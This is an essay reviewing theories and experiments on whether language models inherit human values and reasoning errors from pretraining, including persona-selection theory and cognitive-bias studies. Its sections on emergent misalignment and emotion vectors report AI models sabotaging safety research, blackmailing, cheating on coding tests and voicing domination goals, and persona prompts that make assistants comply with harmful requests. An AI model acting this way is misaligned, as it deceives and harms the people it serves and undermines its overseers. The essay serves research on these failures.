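We can't conclude much from the incidents, because antisemitic abuse could come from a model with human drives or from one with no drives that predicts what an antisemite would write. The incidents also come from finished assistants, so later training may have caused some of them. The reply about cookies is stronger, but it relies on our long experience of colleagues and their motives, and nobody has comparable experience of minds that learned by predicting text.

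The alien actress analogy has the same flaw as the one about octopuses that predicted text for food, because the actress starts with wishes of her own. Simplicia points out that the alien learns her lines because she doesn't want her captors to punish her. A commenter on the dialogue saw no evidence of such an inner agent in GPT-4, or of one forming as the models improved from GPT-2 onwards, and thought the extra intelligence went straight into predicting text. *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?* compares the search for the true self behind the masks to a shell game, in which the victim's mistake is to assume that there is a ball under one of the shells. These objections argue against a hidden agent with goals of its own, but they don't show that the model has human values, since a model with no goals of its own doesn't care about people either.

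John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) distinguishes knowing what people value from caring about it. Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, including whatever they do because of their values, so in that sense it contains their values. But nobody could look through the molecules, find the part that represents what these people care about, and tell another system to pursue it. Wentworth thinks the hard part is pointing to the values, and a system can learn to predict people perfectly without anyone having done that.

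Human values might be easier to point to in a neural network, because the network can't track every molecule and has to summarize. Some networks that learned only by prediction have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of such systems would represent human values about as simply as trees. Even then, the network would only have the concept of human values, and nothing would make it act on them.

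Later training might lead the model to act on its concept of human values. If people rate an assistant's answers, the rule "do what people value" would fit most of their ratings, and the model may learn that rule because it already has the concept. But raters make mistakes, and the rule "do what the rater will approve of" fits those too. Wentworth therefore thought this training would work only if the ratings were good enough to identify human values but too noisy to reveal how the raters go wrong.

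Wentworth gave that a 10 to 20 per cent chance if the simple concept exists, and gave the whole path about a 10 per cent chance. These are guesses from 2020, before companies had built today's assistants. They show how someone can be fairly confident that prediction teaches a model what people value and still doubt that the model will act on it.

### An ideal predictor that is nothing like a person

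Cannell argued that language models and brains end up with similar inner workings because they learn from much the same data, have similar objectives, and approximate the same kind of statistical inference. A critic in the same online discussion replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to AIXI.

AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could have produced its observations, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and uses these weights to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. It could learn from the same world as we do, by predicting what it will observe next, and its inference would be perfect. It would do this by running every possible program, which no person does, although Cannell's reasoning implies that it should think like a person.

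Cannell answered that AIXI would in effect recreate human brains, because the programs that predict human text best would contain the people who wrote it. The critic objected that a model can contain people without those people controlling its plans. The objection seems right, and Cannell supports it by acknowledging that two AIXI agents with identical knowledge but different rewards might end up killing each other. This leaves Cannell's earlier point that written human thought already contains plans and value judgements.

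AIXI is a good counterexample to the claim that the data and the objective determine how a system thinks. But it is poor evidence that language models think unlike people, because AIXI has the unlimited computing power needed to try every program, and a language model doesn't.

### Brains predict too

AI researcher Jan Kulveit's reply to Yudkowsky's post focuses on limited computing power. Kulveit agrees that a model with human-level intelligence could still get better at predicting internet text. But human brains also work to reduce their errors in predicting sensory input, and doing that perfectly is just as hard as predicting internet text perfectly. For example, a friend of Kulveit's analysed data for the discovery of the Higgs boson, and a brain needs a model of colliding particles to predict what such data will look like. Astral Codex Ten draws the same parallel, describing people as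 predictors of the next "sense-datum".

We also learn little about a system from the difficulty of a task it does badly. Kulveit offers the reader a million dollars to prove P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, within five minutes. Accepting the offer doesn't make anyone more intelligent. Another critic of the post imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a system can win a third of its games without learning anything about codes.

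For Kulveit, the useful question is how a system with limited resources can predict most accurately. Random slips, such as most typing errors, take too many resources to predict one by one. But the most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that causes it. For example, to predict a careless writer's answer to the shuttlecock puzzle, a model can take the shortcut and write "30 cents". Also solving the puzzle correctly would take extra computation without improving the prediction.

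This is the most damaging reply to the sober actress analogy, at least for errors. It doesn't show that models think like people in general, and Kulveit doesn't claim it does. A system whose limits differ from ours might reason as we do, or it might produce human-looking output by methods very different from ours. GPT-4, for example, had to model the writing of all humanity, which no single brain does, and it needed more data than a person does to learn a pattern.

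Yudkowsky responded that the post claimed only that being human is not enough to solve GPT's task. This narrower claim is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion about how GPTs think. As Kulveit notes, a phone can remember a 50,000-digit number and a person can't, but we can infer very little from this about which is cleverer.

A further reply suggests asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict the text of a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the conclusion in that text is more accurate than the direct prediction, some of the model's ability comes from following human steps, and those steps lead it to the truth for the same reason they lead people there. Models often answer hard questions better when they write out their working. In those cases, at least, imitation is part of how the model thinks, although the same critic expects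 it to matter less as prediction approaches perfection.

### When the prediction is the action

If a model predicts that a travel agent would book the nine o'clock flight, and its output goes to a booking system, the model has booked the flight. Simplicia makes the same point about safety, saying we needn't care whether an actress playing a drunk is really drunk "as long as she stays in character". She also says that in a language model "The model is the model", rejecting the picture of an agent that consults a model of nice people for its own purposes.

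How much a model's words count as conduct depends on what those words control. A commenter on Davis's first dialogue objected that GPT-4 had only produced words about a shutdown, since a user who wanted to switch it off would press a button. A better test would use an agent that turns its written plans into commands, let it learn that its user was about to shut it down, and watch what it did. Another commenter proposed giving the model a function that, according to its description, permanently deletes the model. The experimenter would tell the model to shut itself down and check whether it called the function or only described obeying.

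*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, 2023) points out that language models still lacked the tight loop between actions and effects that lets people act, see what happens and adjust. Agents that run a command and read the result now have part of that loop. Kulveit warns that closing it could give a system a drive to reduce its prediction error by changing the world. Pretraining would not reinforce such a drive in a base model, because the text is fixed and the model's outputs cannot make the next passage easier to predict.

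So "only predicting" can still be a claim about what a system will do in other circumstances, but it can't mean that the system isn't really acting. Doomimir compares this to a con man who borrows $5 and returns it so that you will trust him with more. He really did return the money, but calling it a trick means expecting him to act differently when the sum is $5,000. Simplicia accepts that such deception could become a problem, but insists that any difference between the actress and her part must show up in behaviour under some conditions.

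To say that a base model is "only predicting" is to claim that its conduct will follow whatever author or character the text implies. If its characters return borrowed money only because the text suggests honest people, they will stop when the text suggests thieves. This matters even if the model has no secret plan.

### What should happen when the author is careful

Simplicia asks Doomimir for a testable prediction about how models generalize, and he doubts that any would be safe to test. Predictions about reasoning errors are safer to test. If the view is right, these errors should disappear when the prompt implies a careful author, so a model that writes "30 cents" in a careless forum thread should write "15 cents" in an answer key. A model like Yudkowsky's actress might also represent the correct answer internally while writing the wrong one, and probes like Laubrock's could test for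 this.

Kulveit's point about limited resources makes the prediction less clear-cut. A model learns to tell careful authors from careless ones only to the extent that doing so lowers its loss. In the earlier example, where half the pages were answer keys, making the distinction cut the average loss by about 0.2. If only one page in 100 were an answer key, the reduction would be about 0.008, or 26 times smaller. A model with limited capacity might never learn the distinction for an error that careful authors rarely discuss. Training on prediction would then have made the model prone to the error everywhere, even when predicting careful authors.

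An experimenter also has to check that the model can solve the puzzle, because an error that persists only because the model can't do the sum isn't evidence of whether it is imitating someone. The prompt should change the implied author without telling the model to check its arithmetic, since that advice might help even a model that is prone to the mistake. If a model that can do the sum still writes "30 cents" in the answer key, it isn't imitating a careless person.

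## The view that a base model inherits many characters

On the third view, a base model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, each with their own errors and values. It might write "30 cents" in a careless forum thread and "15 cents" in an answer key, as two different people would. On this view, we can ask what a particular character values, but the base model as a whole has no single set of values.

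### How the idea developed

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model can infer from a passage what sort of person probably wrote it, and that this inference shapes the continuation much as people's intentions shape what they write. Andreas was answering a common objection that a model seems to have no way of learning about the purposes people write for, because it sees only the documents.

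In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the model from the characters it produces. Janus described the model as a simulator, which can simulate a character with goals without having those goals itself. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan and colleagues, applied the idea to chatbots. The paper describes a chatbot as playing a role, while the model maintains a range of characters who could be speaking.

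### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues develop these ideas, which they don't claim are original, into a theory of AI assistants called the persona selection model. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate personas, which include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. Someone who talks to Claude is mainly talking to this character, and can therefore predict what Claude will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

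Marks and colleagues compare the selection to updating on evidence. Each time developers train the model to give a certain reply, characters who would have given that reply become more probable and the others less so:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × chance that this character would give the reply

Suppose the model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to the Assistant being a competent programmer and 1 per cent to it being a saboteur. A saboteur leaves a security hole in half of all programs, while a competent programmer accidentally leaves one in 5 per cent. Each insecure program in the training data then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is a saboteur by ten. After three such programs, the probability that it is a saboteur is 91 per cent. Saboteurs have other bad habits, so the Assistant will also behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with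 code.

If the user had asked for a security hole, both characters would have supplied one, and the odds would have stayed at 99 to 1. So the theory predicts that the same code can have opposite effects depending on the request before it.

Marks and colleagues add several qualifications. Post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling a software tool, and the model then learns that the Assistant has them. The Assistant is a range of characters rather than one fixed personality, and each conversation narrows the range further. The model can drop out of character or play the part badly. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant's personality explains everything an AI assistant does.

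### When narrow training makes a model malicious

The saboteur example simplifies a real experiment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, reproducing an effect that Betley and colleagues had found and that researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money.

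*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment's two controls. Training on secure code did not make the model malicious, and neither did training on insecure code framed as educational. The second control matters more for the persona selection model, because a teacher who shows students a security hole is not acting maliciously. Anthropic found something similar when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. The model then sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination, but not if the training prompts had explicitly asked it to cheat. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

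Wang and colleagues then analyzed the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns, or features, many of which people can interpret. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data and, out of 2.1 million features, found ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Marks and colleagues note that in pretraining documents it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in the retrained versions.

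Two further results suggest that the training brought out a character the model already had. Training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment, even though it gives the model only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that general malice must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. After reinforcement learning, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning.

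Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where such characters come from in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained four openly available models on subtly harmful material in medicine, law or security, after which 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers to test questions were misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model raised the rate to as much as 62 per cent. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The models' developers have not published their training data, so the researchers used these web documents as a stand-in.

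However, training the models on those human-written documents did not reliably make them malicious, while training them on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. This partly fits the persona selection model, since a villainous answer to a user is evidence about the Assistant's character and a story about a villain is not. But Vetter and colleagues could not rule out that the phrasing of machine-written text was responsible, and the theory does not obviously explain why phrasing would matter.

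It is also unclear whether the misaligned model plays one coherent character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model makes no prediction about this. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training causes the persona model to collapse, besides shifting the Assistant towards darker characters. If so, some malicious answers may come from no character in particular.

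### What the Assistant borrows

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants. They also began its private reasoning with a note to be careful about revealing a secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover.

Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the model almost certainly took the goal from text. But the prompt already included the claim that the Assistant had a secret goal. The result shows what the model draws on when it has to invent a goal for an AI character. It gives no reason to think that Claude had this goal before anyone asked.

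The Assistant also borrows from human characters, sometimes absurdly. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a blazer and tie and would deliver the goods in person.

The overlap between the Assistant and the characters in text is more systematic inside the models. Marks and colleagues describe an "inner conflict" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active both when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and when the model reads a story about someone else facing one. A "panic" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds both to a threat of shutdown and to descriptions of panicking people. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common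 inherited features are. One study that looked for new features in post-trained models found that less than 1 per cent of features were new.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed some of these patterns through pretraining. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Adding the vector to that activity, which is called steering, brings out the trait. Vectors taken from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant. The paper concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". But that tuning may matter a great deal for an assistant's conduct, because a kind assistant and a cruel one could contain exactly the same vectors and differ only in how strongly each is expressed.

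### The assistant axis in base models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters that three assistants could play. They told each model to act as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and recorded its internal activity as it answered 240 questions. In all three models, the characters varied most along a range with fantastical figures at one end and professionals such as evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was near the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activity of the default Assistant minus the average for the other characters.

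To test whether post-training had created this axis, they took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so they gave it openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", then collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. With steering towards the Assistant, more of the speakers in the continuations were therapists and consultants, and fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

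A direction that marks the Assistant in a finished model already marks helpful people in the base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant is built mainly from these human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later. Their experiment is good evidence that the base model contains these characters, but it doesn't measure how often the model would portray helpful people without steering.

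Lu and colleagues also fed the finished Gemma model's role-playing answers to its base version and found nearly the same main differences between characters. This is weaker evidence because the finished model wrote the answers, and a model can tell a ghost's answers from a consultant's without being able to play either character.

### Emotion concepts before and after post-training

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment on desperation and blackmail that the Cosmos Institute cited. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then extracted a vector for each emotion from the model's activity on those stories. The Assistant resorted to blackmail in 72 per cent of trials when they strengthened the "desperate" vector, and in none when they weakened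 it. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent when they strongly suppressed the vector to about 70 per cent when they strongly amplified it.

These vectors respond to the emotion that matters at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, the Assistant or someone in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues found no vector that tracks the Assistant's mood throughout a conversation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes in its summary of the work that the model distinguishes the current speaker's emotion from the other speaker's, but its representation of the current speaker's emotion overlaps with the one from third-person stories. The model can be compared to an author who uses the same understanding of grief for every character.

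Sofroniew and colleagues also measured the vectors in the base model just before the Assistant's reply. The base and finished models showed similar patterns, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made the Assistant more brooding and gloomy and less playful or spiteful.

They also asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. The base and finished models' preferences mostly agreed, but post-training clearly made the model like misaligned and unsafe tasks less. This exception is important for the question of inherited values, because an assistant's refusal to help with fraud matters much more than its preferences among harmless tasks.

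Another problem with treating the agreement as an inheritance from human text is that the base model's preferences may come from imitating an earlier AI assistant. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the base model how it felt about Anthropic withdrawing it from service, it replied that it was an AI assistant created by Anthropic to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", which is Anthropic's own formula for its assistants. The base model had evidently read about those assistants, so it may have been imitating one when it answered.

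Other critics question how much the emotion vectors show. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the test without a language model, representing each story by the average of its words' fixed vectors, which were similar to GloVe's. This crude method picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51 per cent of stories, against 8 per cent by chance, even though the writer of the stories was told not to name the emotion. Being able to read emotions from a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model understands them. This objection does not apply to the steering experiments, because they changed what the model did.

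Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accepts that the representations affect Claude's output but denies that they work as emotions do in animals. Fear reorganizes what an animal attends to, how fast it decides and what it wants, and Goldenberg finds nothing comparable in Claude. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detect emotion equally well in base models and their instruction-trained versions. It takes this as support for the persona selection model, but the result supports the second view equally well.

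### Telling one disposition from many characters

None of these internal measurements directly tests whether a base model has one disposition or many characters, but a calculation shows what kind of behaviour would. Suppose the people in a corpus keep 60 per cent of their promises. This could be because everyone keeps each promise with probability 0.6, or 60 per cent of people always keep their promises and the rest never do. A model that matches the text will behave differently in the two cases.

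| What the model writes | Everyone keeps 60% of promises | 60% of people keep every promise |
|---|---|---|
| A first promise is kept | 60% | 60% |
| Two promises are both kept | 36% | 60% |
| A second is kept, after the first was kept | 60% | 100% |
| A second is kept, after the first was broken | 60% | 0% |

Anyone who asks the model about each promise in a fresh context will get 60 per cent in both cases, and so can't tell which is true. The difference appears only when the same character makes a second choice in the same text.

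Real people fall in between. If half keep 90 per cent of their promises and half keep 30 per cent, the overall rate is still 60 per cent, but two promises by the same person are both kept 45 per cent of the time. The chance that the second is kept is 75 per cent if the first was kept and about 38 per cent if it was broken.

An experimenter could test this by giving a base model a story in which Maria keeps a promise, then measuring whether the model becomes more likely to predict that she keeps another. An increase would not be enough evidence, because models also tend to repeat patterns in the text. One control is to have a different character keep the first promise, which should barely change the predictions about Maria. Another is to have Maria find a wallet instead of making a second promise. If the model is more likely to predict that she returns the wallet when she has kept the first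 promise, the model has inferred something about her character.

Emergent misalignment is a version of the wallet test that uses training instead of a story. Insecure code and a wish to rule the world share almost no vocabulary, but they are connected by the sort of person who might write such code and have such a wish. Vetter and colleagues note that a few narrow examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any training.

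Such a result would count against the idea that a base model has one inherited disposition of its own, but not against the second view, because a perfect predictor that shared nobody's values would show the same pattern. The second and third views agree about much of a base model's behaviour. They disagree about whether we need to know the values of the character on the page or should look past the character to the model producing it. Marks and colleagues focus on the character. They think it is risky to attribute goals to the model itself, but sensible to attribute them to David when he writes Linda a lukewarm reference.

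### Cruelty and kindness by the same route

If prediction gives a model its kind characters, it gives it the cruel ones too, and the context decides which of them appear.

A prompt can greatly change how an assistant behaves even after developers have trained in a default character. Lu and colleagues gave three assistants harmful requests. Without a persona prompt, the assistants gave harmful answers 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time. When the prompt told them to adopt a persona likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65 and 89 per cent. In another test, playing an angel and playing a demon moved a model about equally far from its default Assistant character, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. The risk of leaving the default character therefore comes mainly from the character that might replace it.

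The models could drift away from the Assistant even when nobody asked for a different character. In long simulated conversations, they stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users described emotional troubles or pressed them on the nature of AI. This drift implies that post-training had not replaced the other characters. Limiting how far the models' internal activity could move along the axis cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss of ability on standard tests.

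A base model doesn't have even this loose attachment to one character. Its bad characters may also be hard to remove. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of what models learn from text about AI, reports that all four of its models became emergently misaligned after harmful training, regardless of how their pretraining text portrayed AI. The human villains in that text may have been enough to make this possible.

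### Whether anything besides the persona has aims

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave. They are less sure that personas explain all of that behavior, or that they will still explain as much of it when models get more post-training. Views of the model behind the Assistant range between two extremes. At one, the model is a shoggoth, an agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

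A model that can play many characters could deceive a user without any of those characters lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up. The user is deceived either way, but in the second case, examining each character's honesty would find nothing wrong.

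Some behaviour doesn't seem to fit any character. Assistants that are good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said no and immediately corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to limited ability, as when an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water writes a scientist who gets it wrong. That is plausible for arithmetic, but using the same explanation for all strange behaviour makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour is taken as support for it while anything else is blamed on the model's limited ability to portray a character.

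Marks and colleagues' most telling experiment on this question uses a coin flip. The user's message says that heads will mean a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and tails a harmful one that it dislikes, and breaks off just before giving the result. The model has to continue the user's words, so the Assistant isn't speaking. In one example it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The base version of the same model typically gave heads and tails about equal chances, so in this case the preference came from post-training. The Assistant's preferences may influence everything the model writes, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the result is enough to tell which.

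## Are human-like reasoning errors copied from human text?

People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias. For example, many people accept this argument: all students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. It is invalid because the readers who write essays might not include any students. Far fewer people accept the argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although the logic is the same. In a well-known experiment from 1983, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

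Some base models make the same mistake, but a model could pick up belief bias even if no writer ever reasoned badly. True statements are more common in text than false ones, so a model may favour a believable conclusion just because it is a more likely sentence. Believability is also a useful clue for any reasoner that finds the logic hard. The argument from errors to values relies on a different explanation, that models learned the mistake from people who had made it in writing.

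### The first experiments

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same logic problems to people and to five language models. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers. Three of the models, Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2, were only pretrained. The other two, Flan-PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-3.5, had also been trained to follow instructions.

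People and all five models judged syllogisms like the one about students more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. Instruction training made no consistent difference. Models tended to get the same individual syllogisms wrong as people did, and they were less confident about syllogisms that took people longer.

In another task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and choose which two to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, but most people pick D and 3, even though nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. People do better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age. The models did too, although the advantage was only marginal in two of the five.

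*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on 12 puzzles, most of them famous ones from psychology. The model got six right and made the usual human mistake on the other six, including all three questions in Frederick's test, the source of the bat and ball problem. This is weaker evidence about base models because the puzzles were probably in GPT-3's training data, and because the paper calls the model only "Davinci", a name OpenAI used for both pretrained and instruction-trained versions.

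*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is about popular falsehoods rather than faulty reasoning. Its 817 questions are ones that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. In each of the three families of pretrained models tested, the largest models were generally the least truthful. The best model gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person.

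Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which made that model look worse than it was. But the GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used to choose the questions, showed the same trend. Its largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so the style of the questions alone does not explain the larger models' false answers.

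This is good evidence that base models copy false beliefs. It is harder to show that they copy faulty reasoning, because a model can repeat the superstition about mirrors from memory but has to work out an answer to an unpublished syllogism.

### What newer models do

Belief bias has almost disappeared from some assistants and remains large in others. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared how accurately 14 models judged syllogisms when logic agreed with intuition and when the two conflicted. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points lower when they conflicted. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 35, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell only from 100 to 99.

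Other biases also vary a lot in how often they appear. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases. Across 2.8 million responses, the models behaved as the biases predict in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) also tested whether models err in the same direction as people. Kraishan gave seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, 30 management decisions, each in two versions, one of which added or changed a detail that should make no difference. Of the six biases tested, only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, ran in the human direction. Four others leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but with five decisions per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the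 same outcome as a gain or a loss.

Psychologists often blame these biases on hasty thinking. If haste also caused them in models, longer reasoning should help, but Kraishan found no reliable improvement. The experiment did not test very long reasoning, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 of the 8,192 tokens it was allowed, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 regardless of its limit. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering lowered anchoring on all five items, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

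These are finished assistants, so their results can't tell us what their base models would have done.

### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets (collections of requests with good answers). OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5's had used Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks in question-and-answer format.

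Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing twelve models. The seed changes the order of the examples and some of the starting values. To save computing power, they trained only a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

They then scored each model for 32 biases, thirty of which came from the benchmark of management decisions that Kraishan later used. In an anchoring question, for example, the model plays a manager who decides how much testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The model gives an amount in both versions of the question, but in one it first answers whether the amount will be more than 74 per cent. Scores run from −1 to 1. The score is positive if the irrelevant figure moves the answer as it would move a person's, negative if the answer moves the other way, and zero if the answer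 doesn't change.

If biases come from the instruction data, models trained on the same dataset should have similar scores. If they come from pretraining, models with the same base should have similar scores. These are the average scores over three seeds for four of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo trained on Tulu-2 | OLMo trained on Flan | T5 trained on Tulu-2 | T5 trained on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
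| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The dataset hardly affects framing, anchoring and belief bias. It seems to affect negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news extra weight, although scores for that bias varied widely between random seeds.

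Over all 32 biases, the base model mattered more than the dataset. On average, the profiles of two models with different bases were about 12 per cent further apart than those of two models with the same base, while the figure for different datasets was about 4 per cent. Itzhak and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the models into two groups without any information about how they were trained, and the groups matched the two base models with two exceptions. They found the same pattern in six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

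The base model's effect is real but modest. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is complete overlap, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by dataset scored 0.03. Chance also strongly influenced some biases. For the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what you own, T5 trained on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 with three different random seeds.

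We also can't tell from the experiment which part of pretraining is responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, training objective and training text, and any of these could have shaped their biases.

The belief-bias scores cast doubt on human text as the explanation, at least for that bias. People wrote most of the text that OLMo and T5 were trained on, but only T5 showed the human error. T5's score on valid arguments was positive in all six runs, which means that it accepted valid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments about made-up objects. OLMo's score was negative in all six runs, and it can't have copied that tendency from people, who have the opposite one.

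### What the base models scored

The paper's title attributes the biases to pretraining, but the base models hardly showed the three biases that Itzhak and colleagues report for them in a table. The tuned models in that table are the original developers' own versions.

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias on valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
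| Belief bias on invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The certainty effect is a preference for a sure prize over a gamble that is worth more on average. T5's certainty-effect score of 0.09 was the only base-model score that differed significantly from zero.

Itzhak and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to a latent bias, a tendency that pretraining creates and later training brings out. The swap shows only that something about a base model affects which biases appear after further training. That could be a latent bias, or it could be an ordinary difference in what the two models learn easily.

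A score of zero doesn't show that a base model is unbiased, either. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had already found scores close to zero on the same three measures in the base versions of GPT-3, Mistral and T5, and higher scores after instruction training. Base models often respond to a question with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to a fixed set of answers. They warned that a model might simply prefer one of those answers.

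Lampinen and colleagues found this problem when they used uncorrected probabilities, because several models labelled every argument valid. Such a model scores zero for belief bias because it accepts all believable arguments and all nonsense ones, but this doesn't show that it reasons without bias, since it isn't responding to the arguments at all. OLMo and T5 may not have been responding to the arguments either. Their base versions scored 28.6 and 23.0 per cent on a four-option general knowledge test, where guessing gets 25.

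After correcting for how probable each answer was to begin with, Lampinen and colleagues did find belief bias in Chinchilla and PaLM 2. This is better evidence than the swap for the view that pretraining alone can produce the error. Chinchilla also predates the wide use of AI assistants, so it is unlikely to have learned the bias from their writing.

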